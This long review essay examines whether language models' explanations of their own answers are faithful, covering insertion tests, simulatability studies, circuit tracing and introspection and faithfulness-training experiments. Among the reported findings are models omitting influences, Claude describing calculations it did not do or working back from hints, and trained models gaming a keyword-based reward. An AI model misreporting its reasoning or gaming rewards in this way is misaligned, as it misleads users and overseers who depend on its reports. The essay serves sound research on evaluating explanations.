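Hints are an unusual kind of influence. In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed a more general test that inserts a word into the question. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* gives two examples from Qwen2.5-72B. In one, the premise is that a teacher warns her students about their behaviour in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she wants her class to enjoy a field trip. The model answered "neutral". When the researchers inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", the model switched to "contradiction", and its explanation included the new word.

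In the other example, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that he is outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%, and its explanation was that he could be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%. Its new explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of "greyish".

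A model could pass this test every time by copying the whole question into its explanation. The Phi-CCT, short for phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test, prevents this by also counting insertions that made no difference. It is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each insertion: whether it changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 insertions and gets these invented results:

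| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | a = 30 | b = 20 |
| Answer stayed the same | c = 190 | d = 760 |

"Exultantly" belongs in the top left cell and "greyish" in the top right. The bottom left cell contains needless mentions, and the bottom right contains words that had no effect and that the explanation rightly left out. The score is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

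= (30 × 760 − 20 × 190) / √(50 × 950 × 220 × 780) ≈ 0.21.

A score of 1 would mean the model mentioned every word that changed its answer and no others. The older test uses only the top row and would give 30/50, or 60%. If the model copied every question in full, the older score would rise to 100%, but there would be no correlation, because the model would mention every word whether or not it changed the answer.

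The Phi-CCT has its own weakness, because its score depends on how often insertions change the answer. In the example, the model mentions 60% of the inserted words that changed the answer and 20% of those that didn't. With the same two rates, the score would have been 0.41 if half of all insertions had changed the answer. Real insertions rarely do, and on one dataset only 1.4% of them changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. When changes are this rare, the score penalises needless mentions more than omissions, which favours short explanations.

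The researchers therefore also propose F-AUROC, which doesn't depend on how rare the changes are. They ask a model for explanations of several lengths and measure how well the explanations distinguish the words that mattered from those that didn't by mentioning them, on a scale from 0.5 (no better than chance) to 1. They tested 75 models, most of them open-weight, on three datasets, with explanations before and after the answer. Larger models in the same family were more faithful. But these were ordinary common-sense tasks, in which an accurate model can probably give an explanation that is both convincing and true.

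Checking whether an explanation contains the inserted word is a crude way to judge it. The explanation with "exultantly" in it mostly repeats the hypothesis, so the word might have appeared there whether or not it affected the answer. The "greyish" case is also unclear because, as Parcalabescu and Frank point out, an insertion can shift a model's focus to another part of the text. If "greyish" somehow gave the sweeping more weight, the explanation is right about what decided the answer but leaves out the word that caused the shift. The next section discusses the Phi-CCT as a training target.

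### What these tests assume

Tests that change the input rest on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to these tests because language models often violate those assumptions.

One assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a change in its answer may be due to chance. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating each run or, as in the Phi-CCT study, by always choosing the most probable token.

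Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Yet removing a comma can change a language model's answer. A researcher could insert a comma as a control and measure how often that alone changes the answer. If the comma changes an answer as easily as "greyish" does, the decision was probably very close, and a faithful explanation would include that fact.

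The third assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. But a model may still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can be evidence against an explanation that cites those words as the reason. They also warn that unnatural text may cause unusual behaviour, such as a refusal to answer.

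These are good reasons not to judge an explanation by a single edit. They apply less to an average over thousands of edits with suitable controls, though adding more edits does not solve the problem of unnatural text.

### Predicting what the model will do next

A faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour, a property called simulatability. But if the observer has to predict the answer being explained, the explanation may reveal it. For the park pair, someone who reads "the woman rules out the second sentence" can guess "contradiction" without learning anything else about the model. Hase and colleagues addressed this problem in 2020 with a measure called leakage-adjusted simulatability.

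Later studies test an explanation by checking whether it predicts the model's answer to a different input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would then expect the model to answer that penguins can fly too, so the explanation was misleading if it doesn't.

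When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no, which is inconsistent with its explanation.

Chen and colleagues define precision as the share of an observer's predictions that are right, counting only questions that the explanation bears on. If an explanation lets people infer answers to five new questions and the model gives four of them, the explanation's precision is 80%. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had about this precision on tasks with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations more precise.

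To check the method, Chen and colleagues made a model justify answers it hadn't chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect explanations that don't fit the model's behaviour.

Precision alone doesn't show how much an explanation helped, because an observer who knows that GPT-4 is usually right could predict many answers without reading it. Some predictions also depend on facts that the explanation doesn't contain. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites a case in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and is then asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to guess what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

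*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured the benefit directly by comparing predictions made with and without explanations. The questions were yes-or-no and required background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the explanations, and two other language models acted as observers. Explanations written after the answer raised the weaker observer's accuracy by an average of 31.5 percentage points and the stronger observer's by 15.6. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer helped about as much, with gains of 30.2 and 14.9 points. Explanations of GPT-4's answers also helped human participants, who made predictions for 50 questions with seven variations each.

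There is reason for some caution about the weaker observer's large gain. On one type of question, its accuracy without explanations was only 40.5%, worse than a coin toss. The observers could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from explanations making them more willing to guess.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the largest of these studies, uses realistic cases from existing datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For example, a model might predict whether a 45-year-old man with a certain kind of chest pain has heart disease, and explain its answer. An observer then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two cases in each pair differ in at most two features. The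 researchers drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset and used five language models as observers.

They call their measure normalised simulatability gain:

G = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the observers' average accuracy with or without the explanation. The denominator is the largest improvement possible. For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.18% to 81.44%, which gives

G = (0.8144 − 0.7118) / (1 − 0.7118) = 0.1026 / 0.2882 ≈ 0.356.

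Wrong predictions fell from 288 to 186 per 1,000. Dividing this drop by the initial number of errors makes it easier to compare models that differ in how predictable they are to begin with.

The researchers tested 18 models from five families released in 2025. These are six of them:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
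| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The first and third rows show the lowest and highest gains in the study. Very small models gave less informative explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage. More reasoning effort made little or no difference for the two models tested.

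Even a perfect explanation would not give a gain of 100%, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. An observer who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was less than half of that, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

Explanations also made observers less likely to wrongly expect the model to change its answer for the second case. When the model kept its answer, observers made this mistake 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it.

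The main results concern explanations written for the user. For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also gave observers the reasoning traces. These helped less than the explanations, perhaps because they were more than five times as long and the useful parts were harder to find. Together with the results of Chen and colleagues and of Hong and Roth, this suggests that writing reasons before the answer doesn't make them a better guide to the model's behaviour.

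### Explanations that mislead every observer

For between 5.8% and 15.1% of the explanations in this study, all five observers made a wrong prediction after reading the explanation. These figures include any cases in which the observers would have been wrong without it, so the explanations may not have caused all of the mistakes.

The study found little sign that misleading explanations hide prejudice. In the income task, they were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers conclude that models mainly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant features. However, if a person's race rarely changed a model's prediction, the task included few cases where an explanation could have hidden its influence.

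The explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. The gain was negative for all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen 3 models, so observers did better without the explanation. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30.4%. The earlier example of GPT-5.2 and the swerving car shows how this can happen. An observer who takes a stated principle seriously will apply it to the next case, even if the model doesn't.

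### Does a model explain itself better than another model could?

An explanation might help an observer only because it points out what any sensible person would consider. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Advantage in points |
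|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Claude listed several factors, including her low salary and education. When the researchers increased her education level and time at the company, the models gave different answers. All five observers predicted a model's new answer correctly when they had read that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they had read the other model's.

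A model's own explanation was better in every model family, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The Gemma 3 models write no reasoning trace, so their advantage can't come from rereading one.

But the advantage of having the model explain itself is small, about 5% to 12% of the total gain. Another model's explanation would provide the rest.

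A model could have even this small advantage without observing its own computation. If GPT-5.2 learned in training that people leave jobs soon after joining, it may use that belief both to make its prediction and to write its explanation. Its explanation would then fit its behaviour better than one written by Claude, because its explanation and its prediction come from the same beliefs about employees. Distinguishing this from introspection requires evidence from inside the network.

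The researchers acknowledge several limits. The main results cover questions with two possible answers, and extending the measure to free text is still an open problem. The observers weren't the strongest models available, and stronger observers gained less from explanations. Models occasionally showed signs of recognising they were being evaluated. The gain is an average, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the worst cases. The models also had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, and the researchers don't know whether the results would hold if the models had one.

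### How the good and bad results can both be true

Hint tests suggest that models usually leave out what swayed them, while simulatability tests suggest that their explanations are informative. Part of the difference may come from what the researchers tested:

| Study | Kind of text | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | Edited inputs and necessary words | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral |
| Anthropic's hint test | Reasoning before the answer | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 |
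| Zaman and Srivastava | Reasoning before the answer | Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 |
| *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* | Explanations before or after the answer | 75 models, most of them open-weight |
| Chen and colleagues | Explanations before or after the answer | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Hong and Roth | Explanations before or after the answer | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.3 |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Mainly explanations for the user | Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 |

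Hint tests and simulatability tests could give different results even for the same model and the same explanations. A hint test checks whether an explanation mentions one influence, often one that would make a poor reason, and counts each omission as a failure. A simulatability test covers many ordinary influences and gives credit for anything in the explanation that helps an observer predict the model's answers.

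A hypothetical lender's model bases its decisions on income, job and postcode, but its explanations mention only income and job. A researcher tests it on 100 pairs of applicants. In 90 pairs the applicants differ in income or job, and in 10 they differ in postcode. Without explanations, observers correctly predict the model's decisions for 63 of the 90 pairs and 7 of the 10. With explanations, they get 81 of the 90 right but only 2 of the 10, because they now think postcodes don't matter. Accuracy rises from 70% to 83%, a normalised gain of 13/30, or 43%. That would be higher than any model's gain in the study. But the model would score zero on a test that checked only whether its explanations mention the postcode when it changes the decision.

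Both scores would be correct. An applicant could learn from the explanation that a higher income would help her, but she couldn't conclude that her postcode hadn't affected the decision.

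## Evidence from inside the models and from training

Behavioural tests can't show whether a model's explanation draws on the computation that produced the answer or only on the same beliefs the answer drew on. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network or change it.

Sarkar (2024) argues on theoretical grounds in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that an explanation can't draw on the computation behind the answer. When a user asks why a model gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts, token by token, text that would satisfy the request. A real account of the mechanism would have to refer to the training data, the weights or the internal activity that produced the answer. If the model can't access this information while it writes, its text can't reflect it. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to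 describe. He thinks this applies whether the user asks for the answer and the reasons in one message or two.

He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who submitted a brief containing nonexistent court cases generated by ChatGPT. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that they were real and appeared in legal databases. The lawyers gave the second output more authority than the first, although both came from ChatGPT.

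### What the architecture settles

Sarkar's conclusion is conditional. Some of the information he lists is certainly inaccessible to the network, which can't look up its own weights and has no record of which training examples shaped them. But later tokens can attend to many of the internal states behind the answer. Whether a network uses those states when it explains itself is an empirical question.

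A model produces its answer and its explanation by the same process, but this is little evidence about whether the explanation is accurate. A model also writes "Paris is in France" by predicting one token at a time, and the sentence comes out true because training tied those predictions to the facts. Training could in principle tie other predictions, such as those in an explanation, to facts about the network.

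A model could also describe itself correctly without observing its internal workings. If a network always adds numbers in the same way, it could learn that as a general fact, much as people can know they are colour-blind without inspecting their eyes. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) cites an experiment of this kind by Betley and colleagues, in which models trained to make risk-seeking decisions could describe this tendency when asked.

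Sarkar proposes that a chatbot asked for its reasons should say "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour" and then offer arguments for and against its answer. The arguments may well help, but the disclaimer is too certain, because the architecture does not settle whether a language model can explain its own behaviour.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The clearest example of a false self-explanation comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how some features activate others. They tested suspected links by changing a feature. For example, when Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before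 it answered "Austin". Replacing that feature with the one for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

The researchers found that Claude adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other computes its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1.

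Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain from people's written explanations, which describe carrying, but it had to develop its own method of adding "in its head" without such guidance.

This is stronger evidence than a hint test provides, because it concerns the method Claude used as well as an influence the explanation omits. Claude's explanation is still a good justification of the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95. It fails only as a description of how Claude reached the answer. A user who asks "How did you get that?" may want either the justification or the description.

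In this example, the model may have failed to describe its method because it wasn't trained to, rather than because it had no access to the method. Later tokens may have been able to attend to states that held the sum's rough size and last digit. But hardly any text describes addition this way, and ordinary training doesn't reward a model for doing so.

Claude's written reasoning matched its traced computation in some cases but not in others. For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote out its steps, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When the prompt also hinted at the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to the suggested number.

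Claude wrote these steps before its answer, so they can be causally faithful even if Claude has no insight into an earlier computation. The addition example is a harder case because the explanation came after the answer.

Circuit tracing can refute a particular explanation, but it can't show how often explanations are false. The researchers chose only a handful of prompts, and they needed a few hours to understand the circuits for each one, even when it had only tens of words. Anthropic also warns that some of what the method finds may be an artefact of the tools, and that it captures only a fraction of the computation. A calculation that doesn't appear in the trace may therefore still have happened.

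A natural language autoencoder, a technique that Anthropic presented in 2026, would produce something easier to read. One network turns an internal state h into a text z, and a second network tries to rebuild the state from the text alone. Training reduces the error

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where ĥ(z) is the rebuilt state, so the text has to carry information about the original. Such a text could reveal content that a model's written reasoning leaves out. For the park pair, it might mention a negation even though the model wrote only about the woman.

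This would be evidence that the network had registered the word "nobody", but not that the word determined the answer, because a network can hold information that it doesn't use. A low error doesn't guarantee a true description either. If the second network has learned which state a phrase stands for, the error will be low even when the phrase describes that state badly.

### Injecting a thought

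Researchers can put known content into the network and check whether the model reports it, instead of working out what a state contains. Lindsey (2026) introduced this method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* because conversation alone can't distinguish genuine introspection from invention.

The first step is to record the network's activity on text about a concept, such as bread, and on neutral text. The difference between the two is a list of numbers v that represents the concept. While the model processes a new prompt, the researcher adds it to the internal state h at one layer:

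h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. The prompt tells the model that a researcher injects "thoughts" into its network on half of all trials, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. Nothing in the prompt mentions bread, so the model can't find the answer by reading.

*Introspection or entropy?*, an essay that re-examines the experiment in open models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in only about 20% of trials, even with the best choice of layer and strength.

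Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. The table shows results at the best layer for each measure, averaged over several strengths and excluding incoherent replies.

| Model | Injection detected | Concept named correctly | False alarms without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

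The absence of false alarms suggests that the models weren't just guessing, but a model with a false-alarm rate of nearly 10% could still produce none in 30 trials. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also report no false alarms across a range of prompts.

A bigger worry is that an injection might make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with simple questions, but more with questions that resembled the main one. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report a thought injected into another model as one injected into itself. They therefore focused on layers where its reports about itself were clearly more frequent. Even at one of these, in 29% of trials it claimed to feel as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were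 lower than the rate for the main question at the same settings, so the model still showed some sensitivity to the injection.

### Detecting that something is there, but not what

When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it usually named "apple" (3,542 of 4,733 wrong names). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. A model that had partly recognised "bread" might be expected to guess something related, such as "flour". Qwen seems instead to have detected an anomaly and then given a default answer.

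But the models did sometimes name the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald explained this by noting that adding the numbers that represent bread makes a model more likely to write about bread, whether or not it has recognised anything. They tested this explanation in three further experiments.

In the first, they put the injected word into the conversation as though the model had just said it. In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. In the second, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was at the middle and later layers. In the third, they looked at when the guess appeared. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer.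 One would expect this delay if the continuing injection gradually pushed the reply towards the right word.

They conclude that detection doesn't depend on content. They compare this with the influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, however, report evidence of a mechanism that is sensitive to content, and found that the stored states still carried information about the concept after the injection stopped. Lederman and Mahowald reply that information can persist in a network without the model being able to recognise it. They also found that the models' answers understate what the network registers. When a model denied detecting anything, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times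 higher than normal in the middle layers, before later layers suppressed it.

If detection works in this way, it helps little with ordinary explanations. A user who asks about the park pair wants to know whether "nobody" or the woman in the premise decided the answer. That is a question about content, and a model that could detect only that something unusual had happened couldn't answer it. There might also be nothing unusual to detect, because the shortcut would be part of the network's normal operation. Concept injection shows that some reports depend causally on internal states, which contradicts the strongest version of Sarkar's claim, but it can't show that the reasons a model gives for a normal decision are true. Lederman and Mahowald likewise limit their conclusion to injections, and note that other mechanisms may matter elsewhere, for instance when a model reports its preferences.

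Macar and colleagues found that detection was strongest when a model played the assistant role it had been trained for, and they conclude that post-training largely brings out the ability. If so, what a model can report about itself may depend heavily on what its developers train it to report.

### Training models to predict and describe themselves

*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2025) tested whether a model has better information about itself than an outside observer could have. In Lederman and Mahowald's summary, one model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. The second model had plenty of outside evidence, so the first must have had some further advantage.

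As in the simulatability study, that advantage could come from using the same knowledge and habits both times, without observing any computation. An accurate prediction also doesn't give the reason for an answer. The shortcut network from the park example could correctly predict that it would answer "contradiction" to another sentence with "nobody" in it without being able to explain why. Song and colleagues found that some smaller models couldn't introspect about their knowledge of language.

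Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what happens inside a network. They used existing interpretability methods to find the right answers, then trained an explainer to state them in words. The explainer was either a copy of the network it described or a different network, so they could measure the benefit of a network explaining itself.

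In one task, similar to the hint tests, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a line such as "Hint: A" at the end. The explainer had to state whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. In another task, the researchers gave the model "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of its internal state with the state from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the prediction changed from "France". The table shows how often each explainer got the whole description exactly right.

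| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Replacing an internal state | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model may have scored so low partly because its replies had to match the right answer exactly. But the model also predicted that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had arranged for it to matter in about half. Training clearly taught the model to do something it didn't do by default.

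Qwen was better than Llama at explaining Qwen, by a much wider margin than self-explanations had in the simulatability study. The tasks and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but training may increase an advantage that is small without it.

In a third task, the explainer received an internal pattern from Llama-3.1-8B and had to describe the kind of text that activates it. A language model scored the descriptions out of 100.

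| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned to the smaller model first | 74.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | 63.9 |

The older Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B's internal states as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The much larger Llama did worse until the researchers gave it initial help converting the smaller model's states into its own format. The advantage therefore comes from having similar internal states, and using the same model is the surest way to get them. Llama-3.1-8B also needed fewer training examples to explain itself than Qwen needed to explain it. With 0.8% of the examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score on this task, compared with 35% for Qwen.

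These results come close to refuting the view that no language model can describe its own workings, but they have two limits. First, Li and colleagues trained a copy of the network to explain the unchanged original, which they acknowledge isn't self-explanation in the strict sense. Second, the explainer answers a specific question, such as what would happen without the hint, whereas an ordinary explanation has to mention the hint without being asked.

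### Why explanations can be trained, and why approval is a risky target

A self-explanation consists of tokens that training can make more or less likely, whereas an attribution score follows from a fixed calculation. Any method of scoring the explanation's text can therefore be used to improve it. Training can make explanations more faithful if the score measures faithfulness, but otherwise it will improve whatever the score does measure.

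The usual score is human approval. A rater sees only the question x, the answer y and the explanation e, so the reward has the form R(x, y, e). This reward has the same weakness as readers' ratings, because it doesn't depend on which network wrote the explanation.

For the park pair, most raters would prefer the shortcut network's remark about the woman to its faithful explanation about the word "nobody", so training on their approval would make the remark more likely. Such training can also encourage faithfulness, because raters penalise reasons that are plainly false or irrelevant, and a network that actually compares the two sentences would earn approval for an accurate explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by McMillan and colleagues in which training on approval improved faithfulness in some settings.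 But the improvement is a by-product, and the training discourages faithful explanations whenever the true reason would look bad to raters.

Developers could reduce that pressure by rewarding the answer and the explanation separately, so that admitting to a shortcut wouldn't lower the model's reward for the task itself. They would still need a way to check whether the admission was true, which a rater can't do by reading the text.

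### Rewarding a model for mentioning what mattered

Cheah and colleagues based their reward on the model's behaviour. In their introductory example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must choose whether he did it to be helpful or to take credit. It chooses "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the word "secretly" is inserted. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly", but should leave it out if the word had made no difference.

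Let I be 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

r = 1 if M = I, and r = 0 otherwise.

This is a version of the Phi-CCT for single examples. The researchers inserted either a random word, usually an adverb or adjective, or an opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". For each kind of insertion, they built a dataset in which half of the insertions had changed the model's answer, so a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would get the reward only half of the time.

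For each question, the model received the altered text and its own answer, and wrote 16 explanations. The training algorithm, known as GRPO, compares each explanation with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r).

If "secretly" mattered and 4 of the 16 explanations mention it, the mean reward is 0.25. Each of those four gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6, so training makes explanations that mention the word more likely. If none of the 16 mentions it, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question, so the method can only reinforce behavior that the model already produces occasionally.

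The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on inference questions from e-SNLI and questions about social situations. They then tested them on new questions of the same kinds and on two held-out tasks, one about which sentences make sense and one about general knowledge. These are the Phi-CCT scores for models trained and tested on the same kind of insertion:

| Insertion | Model | Same tasks, before | Same tasks, after | Held-out tasks, before | Held-out tasks, after |
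|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Random word | Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Opinion | Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Opinion | Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

On familiar tasks, the improvement is large in every row, and with inserted opinions the scores rise from near zero to above 0.6. The held-out results are much more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The score of 0.691 comes from one model and one kind of insertion. Llama kept only part of its gain with inserted opinions, and both models fell back almost to zero with random words.

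The balanced datasets also make the scores higher than they would be in ordinary use. A model that mentioned 83% of the opinions that changed its answer and 17% of those that didn't would score 0.66 on a balanced dataset. If only 5% of opinions changed its answer, the same two rates would give a score of 0.36, and about four in five mentions would be false alarms.

### Knowing without telling

Cheah and colleagues also tried ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion changed its decision. According to their tables, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the correct answers rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for inserted random words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for inserted opinions. On held-out tasks, the correlation was only 0.115 for random words and 0.132 for opinions.

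These models had learned to detect influences when asked about them directly, but they still didn't mention those influences when they had to explain an answer. They often gave generic explanations or wrote that the word had not affected the decision. This could happen without concealment, because the training rewarded a one-word reply to one kind of prompt and did nothing to link that skill to writing explanations.

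The finding matters for the results of Li and colleagues, whose explainers also learned to answer direct questions about a network. Accurate answers to such questions don't guarantee that the same models would volunteer the information. The finding may also help someone who suspects a particular influence, because asking about it directly could reveal more than asking for an explanation.

Training a model to disclose one kind of influence did little to make it disclose the other. After training on random words, Llama's score on opinions rose only from 0.038 to 0.057. The paper's results table gives a score of 0.178 for the opposite direction, from opinions to random words, but the text reports that score for training on random words and testing on opinions. The text takes this as a sign that the model had learned a general rule connecting influence with disclosure. If the table is right,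 the argument loses its main support, because it relied on random words being the harder and more instructive kind of training. Qwen showed no transfer from opinions to random words, scoring 0.210 before training and 0.208 after.

### Earning the reward without becoming more faithful

Training can't reward faithfulness directly, so it rewards a measurable substitute, which a model may learn to satisfy without becoming more faithful. Cheah and colleagues looked for two signs of this. They found no significant increase in copying from the prompt, but explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. A shorter explanation is less likely to mention the insertion by accident, but it also gives the reader less information.

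A third problem is that a program awarded the reward by searching the explanation for the exact inserted word. In one of the researchers' own examples, the premise describes a model who poses as a football player, and they inserted "smilingly" into the hypothesis that she is doing a shoot. This changed Qwen's answer from "yes" to "neutral". Before training, Qwen explained that the first sentence doesn't establish whether she is smiling. This explained well why the word mattered, but it earned no reward because it contained "smiling" and not "smilingly". After training on opinions, Qwen gave much the same explanation with the exact word and earned the full reward.

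In another example, a trained model was asked what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. It answered that he needed to make sure the directions were accurate, but explained that he would carry on without worrying about whether they were accurate "or organized in a tutorially fashion". The explanation earned the reward because it contained the inserted word, "tutorially", even though it contradicted the model's answer.

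The high scores for opinions may not reflect self-knowledge. The opinions always favoured a wrong answer, which a model that usually answers correctly would rarely have chosen unprompted. When its answer agrees with the opinion, the opinion probably changed it. A model could therefore earn most of the reward by following the rule "mention the opinion if the answer agrees with it", which anyone who saw the question and the answer could apply. No such rule exists for random words, which may be why those scores were lower and didn't carry over to new tasks. Checking for copying and for shorter explanations wouldn't detect this strategy. A better control would be to train a second model on the first one's questions and answers, as Li and colleagues did, and see whether it reports what influenced the first model equally well.

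Even if a model followed this rule, its explanations would be more useful than before, because users would learn about an influence the model used to omit. But the explanations would mislead users when the model would have chosen the wrong answer anyway.

Training can also bring decisions and explanations into line by changing the decisions. Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered to the original model and used those labels throughout training. But the answer and the explanation depend on the same weights, so training on explanations may alter the answers. Suppose the trained model would say that Jordan wanted to take credit whether or not the word "secretly" was there. An explanation that cites the word would still earn the reward, although it would no longer be true. The paper also contradicts itself about whether the final scores are based on the trained model's current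 decisions or the original model's. If they are based on the original model's, they would show how well the trained model explains the original model's decisions instead of its own. The researchers didn't measure how much the decisions had changed or whether the answers had become less accurate. They suggest recalculating the labels at every step.

Li and colleagues propose changing a model's decisions deliberately, by training it to behave as its explanations describe. For example, a lender's model that claims to ignore postcodes could learn to ignore them, which would make its explanation true. But the training might cover only the cases that developers can test, and the model might still use postcodes in the rest. Li and colleagues therefore insist that where the stakes are high, developers always check a model's descriptions of itself against methods that examine its internal states or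 test it on altered cases.
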